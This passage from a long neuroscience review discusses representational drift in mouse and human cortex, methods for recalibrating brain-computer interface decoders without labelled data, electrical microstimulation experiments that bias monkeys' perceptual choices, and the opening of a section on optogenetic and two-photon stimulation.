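On any one day, different neurons fired at different places, and together they covered the whole route. Weeks later the same neurons no longer fired in that order, but other neurons now fired along the route and covered it as well as before. To check whether changes in how the mice ran explained this, Driscoll and colleagues modelled each neuron's activity from the animal's position, its running, the type of trial and the rewards, and tested each model on other days. Over intervals of 10 to 20 days, only about 7% of the neurons kept a consistent relation to behaviour.

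Even so, a linear decoder trained on one day to distinguish the two trial types stayed above chance for weeks, although it steadily got worse. Most of the neurons that changed had gained or lost a preference, and only about 5% switched from preferring one trial type to preferring the other. Suppose 100 neurons each add 1 to the decoder's output on white trials. If 60 fall silent and 5 reverse, the remaining 35 add 35 and the reversed 5 subtract 5, so the output falls from 100 to 30. That is still enough to tell the two trial types apart, as long as newly active neurons do not add too much noise.

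Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, used the same recordings for a harder test, decoding the position, speed and heading of four of the mice. Linear decoders fitted separately to each day missed the position by 47 centimetres on average, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing, but their error grew on other days. A single decoder fitted to all the days together did worse than the daily decoders, but clearly better than it would have if the code had drifted at random.

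Rule and colleagues found that drift stays only partly within the directions that leave a decoder's output unchanged, though theorists had suggested it might be confined to them. Drift followed the directions in which activity already fluctuates more closely than those that encode behaviour, but it overlapped with the behaviour-encoding directions more than chance would predict. Letting the decoder's weights change by about 12 to 25% per session was enough to match the daily decoders. A brain area that receives input from parietal cortex could plausibly adjust its synapses by that much.

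The single decoder's training data came from every day on which it was tested. So although one readout worked for all the days, nobody could have fitted it on the first day.

In the olfactory cortex, training a decoder on several days of recordings did not help it on later days. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, cemented fine electrode probes to the skulls of mice and followed 379 neurons in six animals for 32 days. To check that these were the same cells throughout, they compared the shape of each neuron's spikes on the first and last days. The median correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.31 between different neurons, and the cells moved by a median of 3.5 micrometres relative to the probe.

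The responses to odours changed anyway. Only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses, and a linear classifier trained on the first day was close to chance by day 32. When the classifier used only the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff, its accuracy fell from 74% to 33% (chance is 25%). The pattern of activity for an odour rotated by about 1.3 degrees a day. Smelling an odour every day slowed the drift to less than half the rate for unfamiliar odours, but the effect disappeared once the daily exposure stopped.

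Schoonover and colleagues also paired one odour with a foot shock. The mice kept fleeing from it throughout the experiment, even though the neural pattern it evoked drifted about as fast as the patterns for other odours. Either the areas that receive input from the olfactory cortex keep adapting, or the mice recognise odours partly by some other route.

### What a rotation does to a fixed decoder

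A fixed decoder can become unable to read a neural code even when the code keeps all of its structure. Suppose two neurons, with rates measured relative to their averages, encode a movement to the right as (10, 0) and one to the left as (−10, 0), and a decoder reads the first number. If both patterns rotate by 5 degrees a day, after 12 days they have turned by 60 degrees, to (5, 8.7) and (−5, −8.7). The decoder then outputs 5 for right and −5 for left, which is cos(60°) = 0.5 of its original signal. After 18 days it outputs zero for both, and after 36 days its outputs for left and right are swapped. The two patterns stay exactly 20 apart throughout, and a decoder that rotated with them would lose no signal.

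The reversal on day 36 also shows why it is hard to repair the decoder without labels. The two points have swapped places, so they occupy the same two positions as on day 0, and the swap can't be detected from the activity alone. After a single day, however, each point is 5 degrees from its own old position and 175 degrees from the other's, so there is little risk of confusing them.

Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) recorded drift that looks much like this in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*. They imaged more than 110,000 neurons across visual, somatosensory, motor and retrosplenial cortex in six mice. The mice walked round a figure-of-eight maze in up to 14 sessions over 47 days, attached to a robotic microscope that moved with them. The correlation between the activity patterns for the same place in two sessions averaged 0.33. The best rotation (or reflection)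 of one session's patterns onto the other's raised it to 0.98. The same procedure on shuffled data reached only 0.50, so the improvement did not come just from having many neurons to fit. The similarities between the patterns for different places also stayed nearly the same throughout. However, finding the rotation required knowing where the mouse was, which a decoder in daily use would have to infer.

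Human visual cortex also seems to preserve these relations, though for a different reason. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, analysed brain scans of eight people who looked at thousands of photographs over about a year. A model fitted to the responses from one session predicted those from another less well the further apart the sessions were. Subtracting each session's average response nearly eliminated this drift, which suggests that baselines had shifted. A shift that is the same for every image doesn't change the differences between images, and the patterns of dissimilarity that Roth and Merriam computed from their fitted models stayed stable across sessions. Each point in a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so the study cannot show whether individual cells kept their preferences.

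Not every area preserves its geometry. Schoonover and colleagues found that the similarities between the patterns for different odours changed along with the patterns, and approached the level expected from shuffled labels, so a rotation could not undo the drift. Some of the difference from maze studies may arise because they chose odours that were very unlike each other, whereas neighbouring places in a maze have much in common.

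### Why codes drift

The usual explanation for drift is that synapses keep changing, through learning or random turnover. Downstream areas would then have to keep adjusting their own synapses to follow. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose that slow fluctuations in how easily each neuron fires can produce much of the drift without any synaptic change.

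They simulated networks in which neurons that encode similar things inhibit one another. When one neuron becomes harder to excite, it fires less and inhibits its neighbours less. The neighbours then help encode some of the inputs it used to encode, so their preferred directions shift towards its own. The network still transmits the same signal through the same output weights. In a simulation of 2,592 neurons, small fluctuations in excitability approximately reproduced several published results, including the rate at which neurons drop out of the code in parietal cortex and the decline over time in the similarity of responses in olfactory cortex.

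In these simulations, a decoder fitted to one day's activity failed on later days even though the network's true readout had not changed. The decoder was fitted to each neuron's preferences on that day, which depend on how active its neighbours are. A decoder trained on many different days came much closer to the true readout. If the brain works this way, the failure of a researcher's decoder is poor evidence that the brain has to adapt its own. The results from multi-day odour decoders fit this account badly, although Schoonover and colleagues trained those decoders on at most four days of odour tests. Experiments could test the theory by checking whether each neuron's preferred direction stays within a limited range, as fixed synapses predict, or eventually wanders to any direction, as it did in a simulation with noisy synaptic learning.

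Some apparent drift may come from behaviour. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 people who viewed the same photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. Their gaze became more concentrated and moved gradually to different parts of the images. The researchers then darkened the parts of each photograph that a person had looked at less and passed the result through CORnet-S, an artificial vision network. The network's weights were fixed, but its activity still drifted from session to session because its input changed. (Probing a network whose weights also change is more like decoding from a brain.) The time between sessions explained only about 0.1% of the variation in the differences between gaze patterns. The study recorded no brain activity, so it doesn't show how much of the drift in real brains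 comes from changes in gaze.

Gaze is unlikely to explain drift in responses to odours, but gradual changes in alertness might affect any of these experiments. A general change in alertness would not easily explain why responses to familiar and unfamiliar odours drifted at different rates in the same neurons during the same sessions. Schoonover and colleagues argue that the animals' internal state could not have caused the drift because the changes accumulated instead of fluctuating around an average. That argument is weak because alertness can also decline steadily over weeks, as Roth and Merriam suggest may have happened to people who grew used to the scanner.

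Peters and colleagues found that drift in four regions of the cortex is linked. The similarity of activity between sessions decayed at about the same rate in all four, with a time constant of roughly 33 days. When one region's activity changed more between two sessions than its usual rate predicted, activity in the others tended to do so too, with an average correlation of 0.66. The correlation was still 0.49 after the researchers excluded the first three sessions and removed the effects of position, speed, acceleration and force. Independent random changes at the synapses of each region would not produce this correlation. A shared influence such as alertness might produce it, as might differences in image quality between sessions, since a single microscope recorded all four regions.

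Whatever causes drift, its form affects how well a readout can track it. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) compares two ways a population of neurons could scramble its code over the same period. Either every neuron changes its preference slightly each day, or most keep theirs while a few switch to entirely new ones.

One adaptive decoder has labels only on the first day. On each later day, it measures which pairs of neurons fire together and estimates the set of preferences that best explains those correlations without departing implausibly from the previous day's estimate. A neuron whose preference has shifted by 3 degrees is hard to distinguish from a noisy neuron whose preference has not changed. When a neuron's preference jumps by 90 degrees, it fires with different neurons, and the decoder can re-estimate its preference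 from neurons whose preferences did not change. In simulations, the decoder tracked sudden drift more accurately than gradual drift at every rate and population size tested. Larger populations helped in both cases because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons.

Micou and O'Leary attributed part of real drift to sudden jumps, which made up about 74% of the changes in Driscoll and colleagues' recordings and about 58% in a slower-drifting dataset from mouse visual cortex. Each figure is uncertain by about 8 percentage points, and the two experiments used different tasks, so the difference between the brain areas may not be real. Micou and O'Leary call the analysis preliminary. Their decoder is an idealised best case, and nobody has shown that a brain area does anything like it.

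### Realigning activity between days

Recalibration means refitting or realigning a decoder after the neural activity has changed. The standard method is to have the user move to known targets, then refit the decoder's weights. This works well, but the user cannot use the device in the meantime, so researchers have looked for methods that need no labels. One is to subtract the current average firing rates, but this assumes that the neurons' preferences have stayed the same.

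A more ambitious approach assumes that the population's activity keeps its low-dimensional shape and only needs turning back into place. Gallego and colleagues (2020) did this in monkeys with canonical correlation analysis, which works in three steps:

1. Reduce each day's recordings to a handful of dimensions that capture most of the variation.
2. Pair up matching trials from the two days, and find the directions in each day's activity along which the paired trials correlate most strongly.
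3. Use these directions to convert the new activity into the old coordinates, and apply the old decoder.

*Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to two people who imagined reaching from the centre of a circle to targets around it. After alignment, it found stable structure over 1,106 days in one participant and 871 in the other. This is compatible with T5's rapid changes, because the relations between patterns can last for years even as the weights needed to read them change. But the alignment depends on matched trials, which, as *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* points out, makes it hard to use when movements vary in length and direction, as they do in everyday life.

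Factor-analysis stabilization, which Degenhart and colleagues introduced in 2020, does not need matched trials. Factor analysis describes the electrodes' activity as

*x* = *Lz* + *m* + noise,

where *z* is a short list of shared signals, the table *L* gives the strength with which each electrode reflects each signal, and *m* holds the average rates. On the first day, the researchers fit this model and train a decoder to read *z*. On a later day they fit a new model to unlabelled activity. Its shared signals may come out in a different orientation, so they look for the rotation *Q* that makes the new table match the old one as closely as possible, by minimising the squared differences between *L*(old) and *L*(new)*Q*. They then rotate the new signals and pass them to the old decoder.

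The method assumes that enough electrodes still reflect the shared signals as they did before, because it uses those electrodes to determine *Q*. It also has trouble when activity spreads equally in all directions, as it may when neurons encode cursor direction, because many rotations then fit almost equally well. This is another form of the day-36 problem. Degenhart and colleagues tested the method in monkeys over five days.

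Later methods replace the rotation with a neural network. The adversarial version trains one network to transform the new day's activity until another network can no longer distinguish it from the old day's. NoMAD, published in 2025, aligns activity using a learned model of how the activity changes over time, and according to Wilson and colleagues it updates only the alignment stage. In the NoMAD study, factor-analysis stabilization and an adversarial method both underperformed on monkeys' reaches. All these methods assume that the user does much the same things on both days. If someone moves mostly left on Monday and mostly right on Tuesday, making the two days' activity look alike would introduce an error.

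### Inferring what the user was aiming at

Wilson and colleagues took another route and used the regularity of cursor control itself. Their method, called PRI-T, assumes, as ReFIT does, that the user wants to move towards a target, but it has to infer where the target is. It uses a hidden Markov model, which estimates a sequence of unseen states from noisy observations:

1. Divide the screen into a grid, for example 20 by 20. The hidden state is the square that contains the target, and the model assigns a probability to the target's moving from one square to another.
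2. Take the cursor's position and decoded velocity at each moment as the observations. Velocities that point towards a square make that square more probable.
3. Calculate the most likely sequence of targets over the whole recording, and the model's confidence at each moment.
4. Refit the decoder so that its output points from the cursor to the inferred target, giving more weight to the moments of high confidence.
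5. Repeat as new recordings come in.

A poor decoder can produce good labels this way because evidence accumulates over successive velocities. If each of five successive velocities is twice as likely with a target at the top right as with one at the left, and the errors are independent, the five together favour the top right by 32 to 1.

On pairs of stored sessions, PRI-T did no better than two alignment methods, factor-analysis stabilization and an adversarial method. On the pairs where correcting the averages alone worked reasonably well, all three methods reached about 90% of the performance of a decoder refitted with known targets, compared with 78% for correcting the averages. All three failed when the neural code had rotated by about 90 degrees between sessions.

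Recalibrating often, in small steps, worked better than recalibrating once after a long gap. After 60 simulated days of drift, the original decoder took 9.6 seconds to reach a target, and one refitted with known targets took 1.5. PRI-T took 7.9 seconds when it recalibrated only once, after the full 60 days, but 1.5 when it updated the decoder in every session. Alignment also improved with daily steps, but it remained about half as fast as refitting with known targets, and the cursor was uncontrollable in some sessions.

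This is because alignment cannot correct its past mistakes. If each daily estimate of the rotation were off by 5 degrees in a random direction, the total error after 60 days would typically be about 39 degrees. With PRI-T, the user helps remove the error. People see the cursor going the wrong way and steer it back, so it usually reaches the target. The path then shows where they were heading, even if the decoder was badly off.

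T5 tested PRI-T for 28 days without recalibration to known targets after the first day. PRI-T consistently outperformed factor-analysis stabilization and a fixed decoder with corrected averages. In the second week, the correlation between decoded and intended movement was 0.14 higher than with stabilization, an improvement of 81%. The fixed decoder partly recovered, from 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 to 3.6 on day 28. T5's neural code had apparently moved back towards its starting point, which the simulations did not allow for because they assumed steady drift. T5 was the only person to use the method live, and switching between decoders during a session may have put stabilization at a disadvantage.

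Wilson and colleagues also tried PRI-T on recordings of a second man, T11, made while he wrote emails, browsed the web and read e-books. With more data, decoders trained on inferred targets came closer to the supervised standard but did not reach it.

PRI-T makes few assumptions about the neurons, but it assumes that the user aims for one place at a time and that the target stays in place for a while, so it suits buttons and menus better than drawing. The old decoder also has to work well enough that its output carries some information about the target. T5's decoder weights from sessions a few months apart had little in common on average, so after a break that long he would probably have to start again with known targets.

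## How electrical microstimulation changes perception and choice

The argument from precedent also depends on evidence that researchers can steer a brain as well as read it. Much of that evidence comes from microstimulation, which passes a small current, often 50 microamperes (millionths of an ampere, µA) or less, through a fine electrode in the brain. The experimenter can first use the electrode to record what the surrounding neurons respond to, then use it to make them fire and see whether the animal's behaviour changes to match.

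### What a train of pulses does to tissue

A typical pulse has two halves. The first excites nearby neurons, and the second reverses the current to remove the charge, which could otherwise damage the tissue. In an experiment on how monkeys recognise faces, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, sent 50 µA in one direction for 0.2 milliseconds, waited 0.1 milliseconds, and sent the same current back. At 200 pulses per second, a 50-millisecond train contains ten pulses.

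As a rule of thumb, the current needed to make a cell fire grows with the square of its distance from the electrode tip, so reaching twice as far takes four times the current. Estimates of how far a given current reaches vary a lot. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, relied on an earlier finding that 10 µA directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometres. By the square rule, 40 µA would then reach about 170 micrometres. But *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* cites an estimate of up to 400 micrometres for a single 40 µA pulse.

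In 2009, Histed, Bonin and Reid found that even low currents activate a sparse scatter of cells, some of them millimetres away, rather than the ball of cells around the tip that both estimates suggest. They used calcium imaging because the current interferes with electrical recordings. The likely explanation is that the current mainly excites axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's spikes, within a region only tens of micrometres across. An axon passing the electrode may belong to a distant cell, and a spike that starts partway along it travels both back to the cell body and onward to the synapses.

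From there the activity spreads to other neurons, especially during a rapid train of pulses, when each small excitation arrives before the last has faded. Pulses in one premotor area excite neurons in the primary motor cortex, and trains in the motor cortex excite motor neurons in the spinal cord. Wu, Ardeshirpour and colleagues, in *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation*, found that the response depends nonlinearly on pulse frequency, so it does not simply grow with the number of pulses. Stimulation can also reduce neurons' activity. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of experiments on the visual cortex by Cicmil and Krug (2015), mentions studies in cats in which weak currents at the brain's surface inhibited neurons that were already very active.

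The perturbation *d* therefore depends on the wiring of the tissue as well as on the current. Most experiments measure the animal's behavior rather than *d*.

### Adding motion to what a monkey sees

In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome showed that electrical microstimulation can change a monkey's judgement in a predictable direction. The monkeys kept their eyes on a fixed point while a cloud of dots appeared elsewhere on the screen for a second or two. Some of the dots moved together in one direction, and the rest jumped about at random. The percentage that moved together is called the coherence. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions it had seen, and got a drink if it was right.

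The electrode was in area MT, the motion area that Katz and colleagues later silenced. More than 90% of the neurons there respond selectively to the direction of motion, and neurons with the same preferred direction sit together in columns. Newsome and colleagues compared the sensitivity of 60 single neurons with that of the monkeys. For 76% of the neurons, the coherence needed to distinguish the two directions was within a factor of two of what the monkey needed.

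The experimenters looked for sites where neurons preferred the same direction of motion over at least 150 micrometres of electrode travel. They put the dots in the part of the visual field that these neurons covered, and made the neurons' preferred direction one of the two possible answers. On a random half of the trials, they stimulated the site with 10 µA pulses, 200 per second, while the dots were visible. The reward still depended on the direction the dots moved, so the monkeys gained nothing by answering according to the current.

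The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites: 18 of 38 in one animal, 9 of 16 in another and 3 of 8 in the third. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 62 tests, split between the two directions. At 29 of these 30 sites, the current made the monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction more often. Newsome and colleagues expressed each effect as the amount of real motion that would have changed the choices equally. A moderate effect in one experiment was equivalent to 7.7% more dots moving in the preferred direction, and a large effect in another was equivalent to 20.1% more.

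A standard way to get such numbers is to fit a logistic curve to the choices:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*c* + *b*₂*s*))).

*P* is the probability that the monkey chooses the preferred direction. The motion strength *c* is the coherence in percent, negative when the dots move the opposite way, and *s* is 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off. The constant *b*₀ represents any existing preference for one answer, while *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the weights of the dots and the current. Turning on the current has the same effect as raising *c* by *b*₂/*b*₁.

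Suppose *b*₀ is 0, *b*₁ is 0.1 per percent of coherence, and *b*₂ is 1. Stimulation then has the same effect as adding 10% coherence in the preferred direction. When the dots have no overall direction, it raises the share of choices in the preferred direction from 50% to 73%. When 10% of the dots move the opposite way, stimulation cancels their effect and raises the share from 27% to 50%. When 30% of the dots already move in the preferred direction, the share rises only from 95% to 98%. The same current therefore changes choices much more when the evidence is weak than when it is strong. The sum inside the exponential behaves like the output of a linear decoder. The current adds a constant to it, just as a perturbation adds *Wd*.

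Stimulation can also make monkeys worse at telling directions apart, an effect that this model leaves out. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes experiments in MST, a neighbouring motion area, that found both this impairment and a bias. Other groups have often seen the impairment in MT and MST, even at 10 to 20 µA. In the equation, it corresponds to a smaller *b*₁. If *b*₁ fell from 0.1 to 0.05 and the current had no other effect, a monkey would judge 20% coherence correctly 73% of the time instead of 88%. Past a certain point, more current biases choices less. Cicmil and Krug report that at 80 µA the bias in MT disappeared and only the impairment remained, possibly because the current had spread to columns that prefer other directions.

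Several checks suggest that the current acted on the signal for motion. The bias almost vanished when the dots were in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover, which a general urge to look at one of the lights would not explain. The preferred directions and the matching positions of the lights also varied widely from site to site. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, later found the same kind of bias in monkeys that could answer as soon as they were ready. The current made them faster to choose the preferred direction and slower to choose the other, much as real motion would.

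### Replacing a vibration on the skin

Salzman and colleagues applied current while the monkey was looking at a stimulus. In 1998, Romo, Hernández and colleagues went further and replaced a stimulus with current. Their monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, one after the other, and reported whether the second had a higher or lower frequency. Vibrations of 5 to 50 cycles per second feel like a flutter, and some neurons in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin, fire in step with them. The experimenters placed electrodes there and replaced the second vibration with a train of current pulses.

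The monkeys still reliably reported which frequency was higher, although both frequencies changed from trial to trial. Their choices were nearly the same as with two real vibrations. To answer, a monkey had to remember the first vibration and compare it with a signal that bypassed its skin, so the artificial activity must have entered the same comparison as natural activity. Irregular stimuli with the same average frequency worked almost as well as regular ones, which suggests that the monkeys did not depend on the exact rhythm.

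However, matching choices do not prove that the sensations matched, because the task tested only judgments of frequency. The current could have felt quite unlike a vibration, as long as the feeling changed with frequency in the right way.

### Biasing monkeys towards faces

Afraz and colleagues tested whether microstimulation could also affect object recognition, which is more complex than judging motion or flutter. They stimulated the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where some neurons respond much more to faces than to other things. Two monkeys saw an image for 54 milliseconds, partly hidden by noise, and looked left for a face or right for anything else. The non-faces included bodies seen from behind, and the faces included masks and sculptures, so the monkeys could not rely on whether the image showed something alive.

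The experimenters first measured each site's preference for faces with an index called *d*′. This is the difference between the site's average responses to faces and to non-faces, divided by the spread of the responses. If a site fires an average of 60 spikes per second for faces and 40 for other images, with a spread of 20, its *d*′ is 1. They counted sites with a *d*′ above 1 as face-selective.

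Stimulation biased choices towards "face" at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites. It did so at only one of the 55 other sites, and that site's *d*′ of 0.94 was just below the cut-off for face selectivity. Stimulation never significantly biased choices away from "face". The more face-selective the site, the larger the shift in choices. Larger shifts also made the monkeys lose more juice, so they were not using the stimulation as a cue to earn a reward.

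The effect also depended on timing. Afraz and colleagues stimulated for 50 milliseconds in one of three windows after the image appeared. Stimulation in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach this area, had effects unrelated to the site's preference. The correlation between preference and shift was 0.64 for stimulation from 50 to 100 milliseconds and 0.54 for stimulation from 100 to 150 milliseconds.

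The monkeys could only answer "face" or "not a face", so their answers don't show exactly what they saw. Later experiments suggest that the effect is more complicated than adding a face to the picture. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* reports that current at the centre of a face-selective region strongly distorted monkeys' perception of faces. It did not affect how they perceived many objects, but it did change how they perceived apples and cartoon houses, which resemble faces in some ways. *It is not just the category* reports similar tests in a region that responds to bodies, and attributes the results to factors that interact in complex ways.

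People can describe what stimulation makes them see, but only patients who need electrodes for medical reasons can take part. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old with epilepsy who had 188 electrodes on the surface of the brain. Current over a face-selective region made faces appear on top of whatever the patient was looking at, and current over a colour-selective region produced rainbows. Other patients have reported much less. Cicmil and Krug describe one study in which two-thirds of the face-selective sites either evoked faces or briefly disrupted the naming of famous ones, and another in which stimulating a well-known face area produced a simple spot of light or nothing. It is hard to say why the studies disagree, because surface electrodes activate far more tissue than a microelectrode and the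 studies used different pulse frequencies.

### Why orderly maps make a crude tool work

An electrode excites the neurons near its tip, so its effect depends on whether those neurons have similar functions. Suppose the current makes 100 neurons fire, and later areas add up their contributions, counting +1 for each neuron that responds most to rightward motion and −1 for each that responds most to leftward motion. If all 100 respond most to rightward motion, the total is 100. If their preferred directions are random, the total will typically be about 10 in either direction, and the experimenter can't know which in advance.

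Neighbouring cells within a column in MT mostly prefer similar directions of motion. In one penetration, the preferred direction reversed abruptly as the electrode advanced. Newsome and colleagues stimulated points 250 micrometres apart, on either side of the reversal, and biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. Clustering also helped in the inferotemporal cortex, where Afraz and colleagues found that stimulation shifted choices more at face-selective sites whose neighbours within half a millimetre also preferred faces.

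The wiring of the cortex may explain how stimulation can have such precise effects even though it activates distant, scattered cells, as Histed and colleagues saw. In the primary visual cortex, columns that prefer the same orientation connect with one another, so a current that excites passing axons may reach distant cells with much the same preference as those at the electrode tip. Newsome and colleagues suggested that MT might have similar connections, but they had no direct evidence.

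The arrangement of neurons in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, is closer to random. *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys* divides these neurons into groups by how they fire during a decision. Neurons were often nearer to those in another group than to those in their own, and the groups formed no consistent map. Stimulating the nucleus affected decisions in several different ways.

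Stimulation doesn't always bias choices, even in an area with a good map of the relevant feature. MT has overlapping maps of direction and depth. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports the effects of stimulating 102 sites in three monkeys that were judging only direction. In two of the monkeys, stimulation caused large biases at sites with little preference for depth, but little or no bias at sites with a strong one. The monkeys apparently relied on some direction-selective neurons more than others. In another experiment that Cicmil and Krug review, stimulating MT biased coarse judgements of depth but not fine ones, although some of the neurons were sensitive enough to support both. As with the decision signals in LIP, a decoder could have read information that the animal may not have been using.

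Animals can also learn to use a signal that they previously ignored. Monkeys notice strong current in the primary visual cortex with little practice, but they need thousands of trials to detect weak current there, or current in later visual areas. Cicmil and Krug report that trained monkeys can detect about 6 µA in the primary visual cortex and 11 µA in the inferotemporal cortex. But Ni and Maunsell found that monkeys that had learned to detect current at one spot in the visual cortex became worse at seeing faint images in the matching part of the visual field. Retraining on images reversed this loss but made them worse at detecting the current. A long stimulation experiment may therefore measure a brain that has partly adapted to the electrode.

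### Planning stimulation in a model

In the inferotemporal cortex, it is far from obvious which site to stimulate or which images to test it with. Mehrer and colleagues chose both in simulation. They used artificial vision networks whose units lie on a flat sheet, like cells in the cortex. During training, the networks minimised

(error on the visual task) + 0.25 × (spatial loss, summed over layers).

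The spatial loss is 1 minus the correlation between how similarly two units respond and how close together they lie. It is small when neighbours respond alike, so training produces maps, including patches that respond to faces.

The researchers then matched the model to each of two monkeys. They used Utah arrays in the inferotemporal cortex to record responses to 4,000 computer-generated images, showed the model the same images, and tried a simulated array in different positions on the model's sheet. They chose the position with the best average match across 64 electrodes, which gave each real electrode a counterpart in the model.

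For each candidate electrode, an image generator produced sequences of seven pictures that gradually changed from one that should drive the site weakly to one that should drive it strongly. In the model, stimulation raised the activity of a unit at distance *r* from the electrode by

Δ = min(30 + *γf*, 200) × exp(−*r*/*λ*).

Here *f* is the pulse frequency, *γ* converts it into extra firing, and *λ* is a distance that grows with the current. The increase in firing is at most 200 spikes per second at the electrode, and at distance *λ* it falls to 37% of its value at the electrode. The model's choice was whichever end of the sequence its altered activity resembled more. Mehrer and colleagues picked the combinations of electrode and images for which the simulated current changed this choice the most.

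In the same task, the monkeys saw one picture from the sequence for 200 milliseconds and then looked at whichever of the two end pictures seemed more like it. On half the trials, one electrode delivered 50 µA at 300 pulses per second. The experimenters measured success by the change in the area under the curve of choices across the seven pictures.

In the first experiment, the predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.53 across both monkeys, so the predictions account for a little over a quarter of the variation between tests. But the monkeys' choices did not shift significantly overall in the intended direction. The second experiment allowed electrodes to be closer together, which gave more sites to choose from. This time choices did shift significantly (*p* = 0.043), but the correlation with the model's predictions was only 0.09. Only one monkey took part in this experiment, because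 the signals from the other's implants had deteriorated.

The model predicted which tests would work better in one experiment, and stimulation steered choices in the other, but neither experiment showed both. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they did not compare the sites and images they chose with randomly selected ones. Without that comparison, the second result doesn't show that the model helped.

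The model also overestimated how much the current would change behaviour. Its formula may partly explain this, since it affects all units at the same distance equally, whereas Histed and colleagues found active cells scattered sparsely among inactive ones. The model's most striking results come from even further outside the tested range. When the researchers turned its activity back into pictures, stimulating a face-selective patch added a second face to a picture of a cat. The simulated current was 1,000 µA, 20 times what the monkeys received.

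### Artificial sight and touch in people

Devices that stimulate the cortex to restore a sense rely on the same maps. In the early visual cortex, neighbouring points of tissue correspond to neighbouring points in the visual field. Current at one point produces a phosphene, a small spot of light that one patient compared to a star in the sky. Prototype implants build patterns from these spots by activating several electrodes together or in sequence. Mehrer and colleagues note that people have recognised simple shapes and letters this way. Phosphenes move when the eyes move, so a device has to account for where its user is looking.

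Microelectrodes inside the cortex need 10 to 100 times less current than electrodes on its surface, which allows finer control. But the number of electrodes still limits the number of spots of light a person can see, and neurons at this stage respond only to simple features such as the position and orientation of an edge. Mehrer and colleagues hope to overcome these limits by stimulating later areas, where neurons respond to whole objects. As of 2025, stimulation in their experiments had shifted monkeys' choices between similar pictures, which is still far from making a blind person see a particular object.

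Artificial touch has a more immediate use, because people who control a robotic hand through a brain implant normally can't feel what it is holding. Current in the somatosensory cortex produces sensations that seem to come from particular parts of the person's own hand. Researchers can move the sensation by switching electrodes and change its quality by varying the pulses, but the result is still a poor substitute for natural touch. To improve it, they have begun to stimulate through several electrodes in patterns based on how the cortex normally encodes touch. When the electrodes produce sensations on neighboring patches of skin, using them together can feel like an edge, and using them one after another can feel like something moving across the hand.

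These patterns work only if the user can tell the electrodes apart. Many of the implants are Utah arrays, whose needles stand 400 micrometres apart. *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination* points out that designers usually chose the spacing of microelectrode arrays for recording rather than stimulation. Two nearby electrodes may excite many of the same cells through their axons, and nobody has established how far apart they need to be to feel different. *Investigating the spatial limits of somatotopic and depth-dependent sensory discrimination stimuli* studies this in rats by varying the depth of the stimulation and its position across the cortex.

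Shaping the electric field has not so far made it possible to excite only chosen cells. *Two-Photon Imaging of Electrical Microstimulation-Induced Neuronal Activity Patterns in Mouse V1* reports a failed attempt to separate the activity around two electrodes by steering current between them. Smaller and denser electrodes may help, but axons from many cells run through the same few micrometres of tissue, so exciting only the chosen ones takes another tool, such as light.

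## How light can drive chosen neurons and change behaviour

Electric current can excite any nerve fibre close to the electrode, but light excites only neurons that contain a light-sensitive protein. In optogenetics, experimenters give neurons the gene for such a protein, called an opsin, which usually comes from an alga or another microbe. Most opsins that excite neurons are channelrhodopsins, which form channels in the cell's membrane. Light opens the channels, positive ions flow in, and the neuron fires. Other opsins silence neurons, for example by letting in negative chloride ions.

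A modified virus usually carries the gene into the brain. Researchers attach a promoter, a stretch of DNA that turns the gene on only in certain types of cell, such as excitatory neurons. Light from an optical fibre then drives all the cells of that type within reach, whatever they encode.

Many neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond most to stripes of a particular orientation, but, as *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* notes, neurons with the same preference hardly cluster. Light that floods the tissue therefore excites cells with every preference, as an electrode would, which is a serious limitation. Unselective light can even interfere with sight. Chen, Benvenuti and colleagues (2022) report in *Similar neural and perceptual masking effects of low-power optogenetic stimulation* that weak light on the primary visual cortex of monkeys masked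 what the animals were looking at.

### Aiming at single cells

In two-photon stimulation, an opsin molecule absorbs two infrared photons at almost the same instant, which together supply about as much energy as one photon of visible light. The chance of absorbing both grows with the square of the light's intensity, so where the beam is a tenth as intense as at its focus, the opsin absorbs only a hundredth as much. A focused beam can therefore excite one cell and mostly spare the cells above and below it.

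Researchers reach many cells at once by passing the laser through a spatial light modulator, a liquid-crystal device that shapes the beam into a hologram with a bright spot on each chosen neuron. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation* describes the most common version, which also moves the spots in small spirals to cover the cell bodies. A second laser images calcium in the same tissue, so experimenters can find out what each neuron responds to, drive those with a particular preference, and watch how the others react.

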